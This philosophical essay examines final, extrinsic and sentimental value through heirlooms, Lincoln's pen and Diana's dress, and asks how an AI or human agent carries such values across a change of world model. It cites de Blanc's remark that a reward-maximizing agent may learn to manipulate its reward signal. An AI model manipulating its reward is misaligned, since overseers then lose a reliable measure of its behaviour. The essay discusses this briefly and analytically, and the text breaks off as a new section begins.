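# Valuing particular things for their own sake when one's picture of the world changes

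## What it means to value a particular thing for its own sake, and why a changed world model threatens it

People value many things for their effects and a few things for themselves. Someone values a house key, for example, because it opens the front door. If the key falls down a drain, a copy or a keypad fully makes up for the loss, because either one opens the door. By contrast, a woman might keep a plain, inexpensive gold ring because it was her grandmother's. If she lost it, a jeweller could make her another with the same weight, width and scratches. She might be glad to have the copy, but she would still have lost her grandmother's ring.

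Attachments of this second sort raise the old philosophical question of whether a thing can deserve to be valued for itself because of something outside it, such as who once wore it. They also raise a newer question, because people sometimes give up the picture of the world in which they framed their concerns. Researchers in artificial intelligence have asked how an agent should carry its goals across such a change. A natural proposal is to ask what each valued thing was for, and then look in the new picture for whatever does that job. This works for the key, but the ring was not valued for a use, or not only for a use, so it is hard to see what the granddaughter should look for.

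### Kinds of value

A thing has *final value* when it is valuable for its own sake, and *instrumental value* when it is a means to something else of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Someone asks why it is good to help others in need, and the answer is that it is good for people's needs to be satisfied. Asked why that is good, the speaker says that it brings them pleasure. The next question is why pleasure is good, and at some point the speaker can only reply that it just is. Everything earlier in the chain is good because of the last item, whose goodness doesn't depend on anything further along.

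The encyclopedia follows traditional usage in calling the value of that last item "intrinsic". "Final" is the safer word, because "intrinsic" also has a narrower meaning. In that narrower sense, a thing's *intrinsic value* depends only on its internal features, such as its shape, weight and material, which it would keep if nothing else existed. *Extrinsic value* depends at least partly on a thing's relations to other things, such as who made it, what happened to it, or how many others like it there are. Whether a thing matters for its own sake is therefore a separate question from which of its features make it matter. The value of pleasure, on most accounts, is both final and intrinsic. The key's value is instrumental and extrinsic, since the same piece of metal becomes scrap when the owner changes the lock. The ring's value seems to be final but extrinsic, though some philosophers deny that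 any value can be both.

A thing has *derivative value* when it is valuable because something else is. Means to an end can have derivative value, but so can other things. A patient is right to welcome a clear scan result because her health is valuable, even though the result does not make her healthy. A single note can likewise derive its value from a melody by being part of it, not by causing it. A sceptic therefore need not claim that the ring is a tool. The sceptic can say that the granddaughter loves her grandmother, and that the ring's value merely derives from the value of that love, as the scan result's value derives from that of the patient's health.

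The encyclopedia, however, distinguishes the ground of a thing's value from an end the thing serves. Philosophers widely hold that whatever has value has it because of other features that are not themselves values. A pleasant experience, for example, is good because it is pleasant, but that does not make the experience a means to pleasantness or its value derivative. So when the granddaughter explains that she keeps the ring because it was her grandmother's, she may be naming something further that she cares about and that the ring serves or reflects, or she may be naming the feature of the ring that makes it matter to her.

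Last, a thing is *irreplaceable* when no substitute, however similar or excellent, fully makes up for its loss. Irreplaceability and final value are distinct, and neither implies the other. Someone who values pleasure for its own sake may not care which pleasures they get. If rain cancels one pleasant afternoon and an equally pleasant one takes its place, they have nothing to regret. For them, pleasure has final value, but each instance of it is replaceable. Conversely, suppose a court will accept only the signed original of a will. The heirs need that particular sheet because of its history, and a perfect copy would be useless to them. Yet they may value the sheet only as a means and burn it once the estate is settled. Scarcity alone does not make a thing irreplaceable either. The last key to an old safe may be the only one in existence, but an exact duplicate would work just as well if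 someone could cut one.

The granddaughter's attachment combines features that these examples keep separate. She values the ring for its own sake, because of something outside it, and as a *particular*, meaning one individual thing rather than a type or a set of qualities that several things could share. Lists of what is good for its own sake seldom cover such a case. The philosopher William Frankena's list, reproduced in the encyclopedia, is one of the most comprehensive, and ranges from life, consciousness and health through knowledge, beauty and friendship to adventure and good reputation. Every entry is a general kind of good. A ring could be included only as an instance of some general good, and any equally good instance could then replace it.

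None of this settles whether the ring really is valuable, since a person can treasure something worthless. According to one long-standing analysis in the encyclopedia, for a thing to be good for its own sake is for it to be fitting to value it for its own sake. But an agent whose world model changes must work out what its valuing is now directed at before it can ask whether that attitude is fitting.

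### Moore and the restriction to internal features

On the leading account of final value for much of the twentieth century, the ring could not be valuable for its own sake. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good for its own sake by imagining it as the only thing in the universe and asking whether its existence would be good. This excludes any value the thing has because of its consequences. Moore used the test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake. A hedonist must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, which Moore found absurd. In a later essay, he concluded more generally that this kind of value depends solely on a thing's internal properties.

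Moore's isolation test removes a thing's past as well as its effects, so a gold band alone in an empty universe never belonged to anybody. In the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's later version, one contemplates a state of affairs as such, without reference to its circumstances or consequences, and asks what attitude toward it would be fitting. This version also leaves out the grandmother, since she is one of the circumstances. If final value depends on internal features alone, two objects that share all their internal features have the same final value, and a perfect replica made by the jeweller has as much final value as the original ring. A follower of Moore must then say either that the granddaughter is mistaken or that what she values for its own sake is something other than the ring.

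Christine Korsgaard, John O'Neill, Shelly Kagan, and Wlodek Rabinowicz with Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen disagreed with Moore on this point in work published between 1983 and 2000. Korsgaard argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions, one between ends and means and the other between value a thing has in itself and value it gets from another source. If these distinctions are separate, a thing can be an end and still get its value from its relations to other things. The others defended the same possibility with examples in which an object's history, rarity or connection with a person seems to be what makes it worth valuing for its own sake.

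This disagreement affects what an agent should look for when its picture of the world changes. If Moore was right, an agent that has lost track of a valued object can accept anything in the new picture with matching internal features, because all such matches are equally good. If his critics were right, such a match can be worthless. On their view, the granddaughter has to find something that stands in the right relation to her grandmother, so she needs counterparts in the new picture for the grandmother and the relation as well as the ring.

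### Goals stated in terms of a world model that the agent gives up

In computer science, an *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to describe the world. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goals are stated in terms of an ontology it no longer accepts. The term comes from work on artificial agents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals take the form of a utility function, which assigns numbers to possible states of the world to represent what the agent prefers. Suppose such an agent has an ontology O₀ and comes to believe that a new one, O₁, is more accurate. It now reasons about states of O₁, but its utility function assigns numbers only to states of O₀, so it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

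De Blanc describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a certain temperature. This goal is easy to define in terms of how atoms move. Then the programmers give the agent a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Because the agent's preferences depended on the movement of atoms, it can no longer rank outcomes, even though it predicts them at least as well as before and may forecast every thermometer reading in the room more accurately.

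One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because the set of possible sequences of perceptions stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which tries to maximize the values it receives on a reward channel. He finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world in certain ways, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. A similar approach to the ring fails for a similar reason. If the granddaughter only wanted certain experiences, such as the feel of the band on her finger and the comfort of believing it was her grandmother's, then a thief who swapped the ring for a perfect replica while she slept would do her no wrong as long as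 she never found out. Few people with such a ring would agree, and those who disagreed would not be confused about what they wanted.

De Blanc notes in the paper that humans also face ontological crises, and he suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later discussion took place, also defines the crisis for any agent, "human or not". Wei Dai worked out the human case in the post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, dated 18 December 2012 on LessWrong.

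Dai begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects as basic items, along with some school physics and a rudimentary psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function only accepts inputs such as coins and furniture, so it produces an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. Dai suggests that people are built rather like the robot before the prank. Everyday thinking treats the self, other people and inert matter as basic ingredients of the world, and human preferences seem to be about those ingredients. In ordinary thought, another person's pain is something like a label attached to that person, and nobody can say exactly which patterns of particle movement would qualify for the label.

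People who learn physics do not usually crash. Dai's explanation is that they keep their everyday ontology and preferences, and use physics only when it improves a prediction. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it will last into a future in which minds can be copied in great numbers or merged into groups without clear boundaries. Dai also does not assume that human preferences can be translated well into a better model. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, so there may be no translation principled enough for people to accept.

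Some readers of the post saw no crisis. One objected that learning that apples consist of atoms does not make them any harder to eat. That seems right about apples, and it is right about keys. Another reply was that a person's brain already contains one process that leads from the state of the world to the everyday picture of it, and another that leads from that picture to a judgment of value. Together they lead from the world to a judgment, whatever the correct physics turns out to be. On this view preferences never become undefined; people merely discover in more detail what their judgments depended on, and may then want to revise them. Dai asked what the first process could be, given that it has to accept any possible state of the world as input. The ring raises a further problem, because the process that leads the granddaughter to think "there is Grandmother's ring" responds to the look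 and feel of a gold band, and the thief's replica would trigger it just as well. If her preference is whatever these processes judge valuable, she values the replica exactly as much as the ring, a conclusion she rejects.

A changed world model threatens attachments to particular things more than it threatens most preferences. Suppose the granddaughter comes to accept a physics with no lasting objects, only fields whose values vary across space and time. She can still find ring-shaped patterns in the fields, which would be enough if she wanted just any gold ring. But to find the ring her grandmother wore, she has to say which pattern now on the table continues the pattern that was once on her grandmother's finger, and the new physics may not give "continues" a clear meaning. Looking for the same particles of gold may not help either, if particles of one kind have no individual identity by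 which to trace them.

### Functional recovery

The proposal from the start of this section can now take a more exact form. *Functional recovery* is a convenient label for the rule of asking what end a valued thing served and transferring the value to whatever serves that end in the new ontology. The item that should inherit the value, if there is one, is the old item's *successor*. As a procedure the rule goes like this:

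1. Take a valued item that has no clear counterpart in the new ontology.
2. Ask why the agent cares about it, and write down the further end that the answer names.
3. If that end has no clear counterpart either, ask the same question about the end, and go on until the answer is something that the new ontology can express.
4. Find whatever brings about or promotes this end according to the new ontology.
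5. Give that thing the old item's value, in proportion to how well it serves the end.

Participants in the online discussion have put forward two versions of the idea. In a comment under Dai's post, one advises people who no longer know how to apply a valued concept to keep asking why they care about it until they reach concepts that have a canonical reduction, meaning a single natural way of restating them in the terms of the better theory. This closely resembles the encyclopedia's chain of questions, except that the encyclopedia's chain stops at whatever is good for its own sake, while the commenter's stops at whatever the new theory can express. The advice works if the questioner reaches something expressible by the time they run out of answers. This isn't guaranteed, because a person may reach something they value for its own sake that has no canonical reduction.

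The other version, from a later discussion of shifts in ontology, is a general claim that when people discover that something they valued does not exist in the form they supposed, one of three things is true. Either something in the new ontology corresponds to it, as collections of atoms correspond to the people whom earlier generations believed had immortal souls; or people really valued something that accompanied it and does exist; or treating it as valuable was a rule of thumb for reaching good outcomes, which they can now pursue directly. On this view, the shift does no harm to their values in any of the three cases. The same writer adds that surviving such shifts may be what makes something a value. If so, no example could show the claim to be wrong, because any attachment that didn't survive would count as never having been a value.

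The procedure gives the right results for the key. Its owner wants it to open the door. Described in terms of particles or fields, the door still has a bolt that moves or stays put, so the questioning can stop at once. The successor is any arrangement that moves the bolt when the owner wishes, such as a new key or a four-digit code. It need not resemble the old key at all, and the owner need not have thought of it in advance. If the old key no longer moves the bolt, it loses all its value.

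Even so, the procedure does not give a unique answer. The owner wants to unbolt the door to get into the house, and wants to get into the house to be warm and safe at night. If we stop at unbolting the door, a code inherits the key's value. If we stop at getting into the house, an open window would also do, and if we stop at being warm and safe, so would a friend's spare room. Under step 3, we stop at the earliest end that the new ontology can express, but that is a convention, and a different one would have picked a different successor. The choice of convention does little harm in the case of the key, because the owner wants each end for the sake of the next and can say how much each matters.

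The granddaughter cares about the ring because it was her grandmother's. Step 2 requires a further end, and this answer may not contain one. A questioner could suggest some. Perhaps the ring reminds her of her grandmother, but a good photograph or an hour of recorded conversation might do that better. Perhaps it ties her to the rest of the family, but a yearly reunion would tie her more firmly. Perhaps it comforts her, but other things comfort people too. Each suggestion has some merit, since a thing can have final value and also be useful.

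We can test how much of the ring's value these ends explain by offering her the photographs, the reunion and the comfort in exchange for it, all of better quality than the ring ever provided. If she accepts and feels that nothing is missing, the questioner was right, and she had mistaken a means for an end, as people sometimes do. But if she refuses, or accepts because she needs what is on offer and still regards the ring as a loss that the exchange did not make up for, the listed ends did not account for all of its value. The questioner can then reply only by proposing another end that the substitutes failed to serve. If every such end is one that only this ring could serve, such as having the very thing her grandmother wore, then it is just possession of the ring under another description, and the questioning has stopped at the ring itself.

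At that point functional recovery cannot help. It can transfer the ring's usefulness to other things, but that leaves out the part of the value that the granddaughter refused to trade. Or it can leave the value on the ring, but she no longer knows what the ring *is* in her new picture of the world. The first possibility in the three-part claim about values is that something in the new ontology corresponds to the ring. This may well be true, but she still has to establish the correspondence. If the ring and the jeweller's replica lie side by side on the table, the new ontology contains two patterns with the same internal features, both equally good at every job a ring can do. The key's owner could use purpose to identify replacements for the key, but the granddaughter cannot use it to decide which of the two patterns to keep.

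Something other than a shared purpose might pick out the ring's successor in the new ontology. An unbroken history leading back to her grandmother's finger would distinguish the ring from its replica, if the new ontology can express such a history. Position in a structure might also pick out a successor, as in de Blanc's method, which matches the states of one model to the states of another by how they behave. In some cases, a thing may have a successor only because the person attached to it comes to accept one. Harder cases than a ring can test whether any such criterion picks out a successor, and whether it picks out the right one.

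## Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress

The claim that functional recovery fails for the grandmother's ring assumed that a ring can be valuable for its own sake because of who wore it. If Moore was right, nothing is valuable in that way. The granddaughter must then care about the ring for the sake of something else, even if she cannot say what. A patient enough questioner might find out what it is and ask what else would serve the same purpose. So the limit on functional recovery seems to depend on whether extrinsic final value exists.

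Philosophers have mostly tested this with a pen, a dress and a coat. As Miles Tucker notes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016), the cases are now so familiar that many authors merely mention them and treat the matter as settled. Tucker thinks all three examples fail.

### The three objects

*Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan 1998) discusses the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. The pen was then a means to an enormous good, and it will never be one again. Yet Kagan suggests that because of this history people could now reasonably value the pen for its own sake, and that destroying it would make the world worse. He argues only that philosophers should leave this possibility open. The suggestion is still bold, because he thinks that most or all of the pen's final value is due to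 the instrumental value it once had, whereas a house key loses its value when it stops opening the door.

Functional recovery gives odd results here. If we ask what the pen was for, we could say signing a document, which any pen can do, or freeing people, which this pen can no longer help with. Neither answer gives anyone a reason to look after the pen today.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the example of a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales, which they say her admirers value just because it was hers. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means to an indirect connection with somebody the admirer finds important. They reply that a wish for such a connection may help cause the admirer's attitude without being what the admirer values the dress for. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because humans have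 left it untouched. Those people would still value it even if they could never visit, so they do not value it merely for bringing them into contact with something untouched. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also mention Napoleon's hat and a gun from the battle of Verdun, and add that each of Napoleon's hats might be worth considerably less if many were still around.

Korsgaard's example of a mink coat is older than the examples of the pen and the dress. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) observed that people who want a mink coat will not accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer. Someone might list the coat among the things they have always wanted, along with travel or peace of mind. But if humans did not feel the cold, nobody would have thought about coats at all. Korsgaard concluded that people can value a coat partly for its own sake, on the condition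 that it is useful.

Of these examples, only the pen and the dress are, like the ring, particular things that people value for what happened to them. Fletcher (2009) points out in *Sentimental Value* that the mink coat's usefulness is a condition of its final value and need not be one of the features that make it valuable, whereas a keepsake's history is what makes it valuable. The coat is also replaceable, unlike the ring. If it burns, its owner can buy another and may miss nothing about the old one, unless something memorable happened in it. The coat is therefore at most an example of final value that depends on outside circumstances.

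### What a value rests on and what confers it

Korsgaard also gave a general argument, which assumed that a thing has intrinsic value only if the source of its goodness lies in the thing itself. But the things people pursue as ends are good because people take an interest in them or rationally choose them. The source of their goodness is therefore outside them, so their value is extrinsic as well as final.

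Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject this argument but accept its conclusion. They say that "source" can mean either the features that make an object good or whatever confers value on an object with those features. They illustrate the difference with chess. Whether a move is legal rests on features of the move and the position on the board. But moves with those features are legal because of a convention among people, which is not itself on the board.

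Suppose that human desires confer all value, and that someone desires pleasure simply for how it feels. The desire is separate from the pleasure, but the pleasure's value rests only on how it feels, so Moore's restriction to internal features would still hold. Even if Korsgaard was right about where value comes from, it doesn't follow that any value rests on a thing's relations to other things.

We can distinguish an object's features from the attitude that confers value on it in two ways. First, when people act for the sake of an object, they give its features as their reasons and don't usually cite their own desire for it. Second, an attitude can apply to circumstances in which nobody has it. A collector can want a painting to survive even in a future where no one, including the collector, cares about it any more. If the collector's present attitude confers value on the painting in that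 future, it does so even though nobody will have that attitude then.

None of this undermines the example of the dress. Admirers say they value it because it belonged to Diana, which is a relation to another person. Whether or not their admiration gives the dress its value, that value depends partly on something outside the dress.

The distinction also helps someone whose picture of the world changes. The granddaughter keeps her attitudes, so whatever they contributed to the ring's value remains if she still loves her grandmother. But she has to find again the feature the value rested on, which involves another person and part of the past. She would be wrong to infer from the strength of her feelings that any ring-shaped thing they now attach to must be the right one.

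### Moving the value from the dress to a state of affairs

A follower of Moore can accept all of this about Diana's admirers and still deny that the dress has final value. They can say that the final value belongs instead to a state of affairs, namely that Diana's dress exists. Having belonged to Diana is external to the dress but internal to that state, just as having four seats is internal to a car. The state can then have intrinsic value without violating Moore's rule. Anyone can do the same with any object and any relation, so if this move is legitimate, no example of this kind could refute Moore.

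Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain why many philosophers find the move attractive. Logicians have good formal tools for "it is good that". Values are easier to add up if they all belong to one sort of item. And if being valuable means being worth preferring or promoting, only states seem to qualify, because someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple. Tucker makes a similar point about ends in *From an Axiological Standpoint*. I can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but Lucy herself cannot be my aim.

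The first reply is that the proposal gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness is valuable, so the state gets its value from the thing. Fletcher likewise finds it hard to see how the existence of Shakespeare's quill could be finally valuable if the quill were not. One can even value a thing without valuing its existence. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen borrow an example from Elizabeth Anderson, in which someone who loves a gravely ill man hopes, out of love, that he will die quickly and mercifully. They also suspect that people can treasure the dress and want to protect it without thinking that the world is better because it exists.

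That seems right as a description of how people explain their attachments, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that talk of valuable objects is just loose talk about valuable states. Such a person has to say which state they mean, which is hard. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen list several candidates: the dress's existence might be good, its ceasing to exist might be bad, or its ceasing to exist might be bad only if somebody destroyed it on purpose.

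Anyone who writes values as a function of states, as in de Blanc's utility functions, has to make this choice. The table gives three such functions for the dress. Only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

| What the function counts | The dress survives | An accident destroys it | Someone destroys it on purpose | Nobody ever made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its existence is good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
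| Its loss is bad | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only deliberate destruction is bad | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An agent with any of these functions would refuse to burn the dress, so its refusal would not reveal which function it had. Its views and choices in other cases could. With the function in the top row, the agent thinks the world would be worse if nobody had made the dress. With the middle row, it thinks a world where nobody made the dress is as good as one where the dress survives and better than one where it is lost. With the bottom row, it would not pay for a smoke alarm. A person who simply treasures the dress may never have had a view on these comparisons.

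Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen credit Ingmar Persson with another candidate, the state that the dress belonged to Diana. This avoids the complaint about the cart and the horse, because the dress's value does not explain why its having belonged to her should be good. But they see no reason to think it is good that she owned this dress. That state would also be a strange thing for a guardian of the dress to value, because Diana would still have owned the dress even if it burned tomorrow.

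Valuing the state that Diana's dress exists, instead of the dress itself, does not make the value easier to carry into a new ontology. The dress and Diana are constituents of that state, so an agent must identify both in the new ontology before it can translate the state. It could avoid this by using a general description, such as "a dress of this cut and colour exists", but a replica would also satisfy that description.

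The agent also cannot easily work back from the value of a state to the object in it that people treasured, which is the one it should look after. A natural rule would be that a thing is valuable if it has some property and it is good that there are things with that property. Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, shows that on this definition, if anything is valuable, everything is. His example is a piece of chocolate, but the reasoning carries over to the dress. Suppose it is good that there are things that belonged to Diana. Necessarily, there are such things if and only if there are things *such that something belonged to Diana*. So it must also be good that there are things with this second property. But every object has it, so every object is valuable, including every bus shelter. Parsons avoids this result by counting only intrinsic properties when people call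 one object valuable and another not. This works for chocolate, but it excludes the dress as well as the bus shelters, because having belonged to Diana is not an intrinsic property.

Tucker has a further reason to prefer states. Suppose Charlie is valuable because he is kind. Tucker argues that if both Charlie and the state of his being kind have final value, we have counted one good twice. We should therefore attribute final value only to the state, because it already includes everything that explains its value. But counting both is a mistake only if we add the two values as if they were independent. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't do that, since they think the state gets whatever value it has from the thing.

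Tucker grants that the worry may not be decisive, and asks what would follow if particular things did have final value. He thinks we would then have two concepts of final value, one for states, which calls for desire and promotion, and one for things, which may call for love, respect, care or maintenance. He regards the value of things as a minor matter for value theory, which he thinks is mainly concerned with ranking lives, outcomes and worlds. He may be right, but someone who wants to know how to go on treating a keepsake still needs to know what deserves the care and maintenance. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the reduction looks compelling only to people who believe that preferring and promoting are the only proper responses to value. They later answered critics of this part of their view, again by analysing value in terms of fitting responses.

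### Tucker's argument about the pen

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker does not rely on the claim that only states have value. He takes three accounts of final value that Moore's critics themselves have proposed and argues that the famous examples fail on each of them. On one account, final value is non-derivative. For the pen, the argument goes like this:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value.
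2. If the pen has instrumental value, it has it because something else is valuable, in this case emancipation.
3. "Because of" is transitive. If A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else is valuable.
5. But a thing has final value only if it does not have that value because something else is valuable.
6. So the pen does not have final value.

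Kagan supplies the first premise himself, and the second follows from what instrumental value is. The coat example fails in the same way, since Korsgaard says the coat's value depends on its usefulness.

The dress needs separate treatment because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen never claim that its value depends on usefulness. Tucker argues that it depends on the value of Diana's life and actions, since the dress would have had a different value if she had been a villain. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen nearly concede this when they write that the final value of such things comes from the importance of another thing. But importance is not the same as value, and people who treasure a gun from Verdun need not think that the battle was good or that anything good came of it. Tucker counts the gun among the examples his argument refutes, but his premise is less obvious for the gun than for the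 pen.

The pen also lacks final value on the other two accounts. On the fitting-attitudes account, only things that merit care for their own sakes have final value. Tucker takes this to mean that it is fitting to care about the thing, but not because it is fitting to care about something else. It is fitting to care about the pen, however, only because it is fitting to care about emancipation. On the contributory account, a thing has final value only if it adds to the value of the world directly, and not because something else does. The pen would add value only because emancipation does.

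Tucker argues against weakening the test so that the pen's value counts as non-derivative. Under the weaker test, a value is derivative only if it depends *entirely* on the value of something else, and the pen's value also depends on the fact that Lincoln held it. But a knife's instrumental value depends partly on the shape of its blade, so it would count as non-derivative too, as would nearly every other value.

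Questioning the first premise is more promising. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention, in discussing the coat, that its final value might rest on the property that makes it useful rather than on its usefulness. Similarly, the pen's value might rest on Lincoln's having signed the Proclamation with it rather than on the good this did. Tucker would presumably reply, as he does about the villain, that nobody would treasure the pen if the document had been trivial. That is true, but it may only mean that the document's importance is a condition that must hold for the signing to give the pen value. Tucker says that a thing is valuable "because of" anything that even partly explains its value, and he may want to include conditions too. We can't tell from the examples alone whether he should.

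Even if all his premises are true, Tucker has not shown that extrinsic final value doesn't exist. He admits that his argument may not cover O'Neill's example of a forest untouched by human hands, because it isn't clear what other valuable thing the forest would derive its value from. He is confident that he could deal with such cases in another way, but he does not try.

Tucker thinks Moore's critics noticed that the dress is not a mere means and wrongly inferred that it must be valuable as an end, when it could have another kind of value, such as the value of a sign. They also moved too quickly from the fact that people *value* the dress to the claim that it *is* valuable. He says they had found sentimental value, which is roughly a thing's capacity to arouse somebody's sentiments. It belongs mainly to particular things, such as a letter from a friend, and depends on a relationship between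 the thing and a person. It is always value *for* someone, whereas final value is impartial. Lincoln's pen seems to have impartial value only because so many people have feelings about Lincoln. Tucker does not mean to belittle such attachments, and he agrees that a thing can have sentimental value even if it brings about nothing else worth having.

### Sentimental value and valuing for its own sake

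Before Tucker, Fletcher had defined sentimental value as a kind of final value. A thing has it when it is valuable for its own sake because of certain relations, such as having belonged to a relative, friend or lover, or having played a part in a significant experience. The value arises only where there is affection, but it can remain after the affection ends. Years after a romance, two people may be indifferent to each other, while a place they used to visit still matters to one of them. This is hard for Tucker to explain if the value is simply a capacity to arouse feelings, though he could reply that the place still arouses some.

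Fletcher argues against the view that keepsakes are only means to comfort or pleasant memories, using the kind of exchange that the questioner offered the granddaughter. He thinks that for many keepsakes it would be reasonable to refuse the exchange, and reasonable to regret having made it. He allows that people would give up a beloved sweater for enough of some other good, but says this only shows that they care about more than one thing. People also keep a dead spouse's belongings while knowing that they would be less unhappy without them. Fletcher then considers a broader instrumental view, on which a keepsake serves to honour a dead relative. He replies that a person might sell the keepsake to fund the relative's favourite charity, know that this honours the relative more, and still reasonably regret that the keepsake is gone.

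Anthony Hatzimoysis agrees that a sentimental object is valuable for its own sake, but he objects to calling this value "final". In *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2008) attributes two worries to him. The first is that Korsgaard's examples make final value depend on usefulness, which would leave out broken ivory combs and sea pebbles. The second is that "final" suggests the final point of an activity or an ultimate part of human well-being, so Hatzimoysis prefers "complete value". Fletcher answers that final value can rest on many relations besides usefulness, and that "final" here just means "not instrumental". Little of this dispute is about the objects themselves, since Hatzimoysis and Fletcher, like Tucker, think that a broken comb can matter to someone without being useful to them.

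The remaining disagreement with Tucker is about what "for its own sake" means. In a blog post, *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that Tucker has exposed a badly worded definition. According to Chappell, whether the pen has final value depends on the kind of care it merits, not on why it merits that care. If it is fitting to want the pen to go on existing, and not merely as a means, then the pen has final value, even if this is fitting only because emancipation mattered so much.

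A reader objected in the comments that "not as a means" covers too much. Someone may hope, not as a means to anything, that an x-ray will show no broken bone, yet the x-ray hardly has final value. Chappell replied that the pen is harder to replace than the x-ray, since any equally informative sign could take the x-ray's place. Chappell also argued that it is fitting to take an interest in the pen that goes beyond our interest in the events it was part of, whereas we have no reason to care about the x-ray beyond our reason to care about health.

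The answer about replacement is the weaker of the two. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) shows why with the case of Candace, who loses a ring while moving house. Her partner got the ring from a grandmother and takes a special joy in holding it and feeling connected with the past. Candace has no feelings about the ring herself and wants it back only for her partner's sake, yet she too may think that no other ring will do. So a person can regard a thing as irreplaceable without valuing it for its own sake. Conversely, a cyclist might admire a bicycle for its own sake because of its sleek design, yet be content with another of the same model. Tenen concludes that Fletcher's exchange test can go wrong in both directions.

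The granddaughter's refusal to trade her ring is only some evidence that she values it for its own sake, because Candace might refuse the same trade. To tell the two women apart, we have to ask for their reasons.

Tenen builds his account on reasons of this kind. He argues that to value something *non-finally* is to be disposed to see reasons to protect it, seek it out and so on because one wants it to contribute to something else, either by causing it or by being part of it. To value something *finally* is to see at least some such reasons that do not come from a desire of that sort. Candace searches for the ring because she wants it to make her partner happy. The granddaughter may also want her ring to comfort her, but she would see a reason to protect it simply because it was her grandmother's. On this account, she can value the ring finally even though her reason derives from how much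 her grandmother matters to her, because that reason does not come from wanting the ring to contribute to something else.

Tenen describes attitudes and leaves open whether it is ever apt to value an heirloom in this way. Tucker could still argue that it is not, but he would need a new argument, because in his existing one he treats every care that derives from another care as care for the sake of something else.

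Philosophers have used "final" both for the point where there is nothing more to say about why a thing is valuable and for the point where the thing has no further purpose to serve. Chappell separated similar questions in an earlier post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), where he said that people may value a memento non-instrumentally for connecting them with someone, and that whether the memento is itself of ultimate concern is a further question. Tucker has a good case that explanation does not stop at the pen, since we can explain the pen's value further by talking about emancipation. But functional recovery follows a chain of purposes, which can still stop at the pen.

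### Whether a derivative value is easier to move

Even if Tucker is right that the pen's value is derivative, functional recovery does not yield a successor to it. The value derives from how the pen was used in 1863, and keeping the pen does not make anyone freer now. If the questioner treats emancipation as the end and looks for whatever promotes it today, the search may lead to a campaign against forced labour. That campaign may deserve far more support than any pen, but it is not the pen's successor, because its supporters would have had just as much reason to back it if the pen had been safe in its case.

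Whether a derivative value can move depends on the relation through which the thing gets it. A key is valuable because it can open a door, and a locksmith can make another key that opens the same door. An x-ray is valuable because it indicates the patient's health, and another test can indicate it just as well. The pen gets its value from emancipation because Lincoln signed the Proclamation with it. The signing is over, so nobody can make another object that stands in that relation. A derivative value is therefore easy to move when new things can stand in the relevant relation, but when they cannot, it can be as hard to move as any final value.

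A different rule would suit the pen better. We could find out what gave the thing its value and through what relation, then look in the new ontology for whatever stands in the same relation to the same source. This is no longer functional recovery, because it does not mention a purpose. It also requires the new ontology to represent Lincoln, the signing and the pen's survival since then. Someone who thinks that the pen has extrinsic final value would disagree with Tucker about what kind of value it has, but would carry out the same search, because on that view the pen's value depends on the same relation.

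Tucker's account of sentimental value doesn't show that a thief's undetected replica would do as well as the ring, even if the ring's value to the granddaughter is a capacity to arouse her sentiments and the replica has an equal capacity. Tucker denies that sentimental value is instrumental, so he cannot say that the ring's purpose is to produce those feelings. The feelings also depend on what she believes about the ring's past, and she would probably lose them if she learned of the swap. The Blog of the APA's *On Sentimental Value* (2025) illustrates this with a grandmother's necklace, which has sentimental value because it was hers and would have had none if the writer had happened to find it in a shop. Saying that such value is only value for a particular person doesn't help either. The granddaughter wants to know how to stay true to her own attachment, and she can ask that even if rings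 have no value apart from their value to particular people.

Other objects may get value from the same source without being substitutes. If Lincoln's inkwell from that day had also survived and the pen were then lost, people might pay the inkwell more attention, and a museum might move it to the middle of the room. But the inkwell would not take over the pen's value, because it already had whatever value it gets from the signing.

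## An original painting and its perfect copy

A painting with a perfect copy is a harder test of functional recovery than Lincoln's pen. Nobody has to choose between the pen and a flawless duplicate, but the copy of the painting is already on the wall and does everything the original does.

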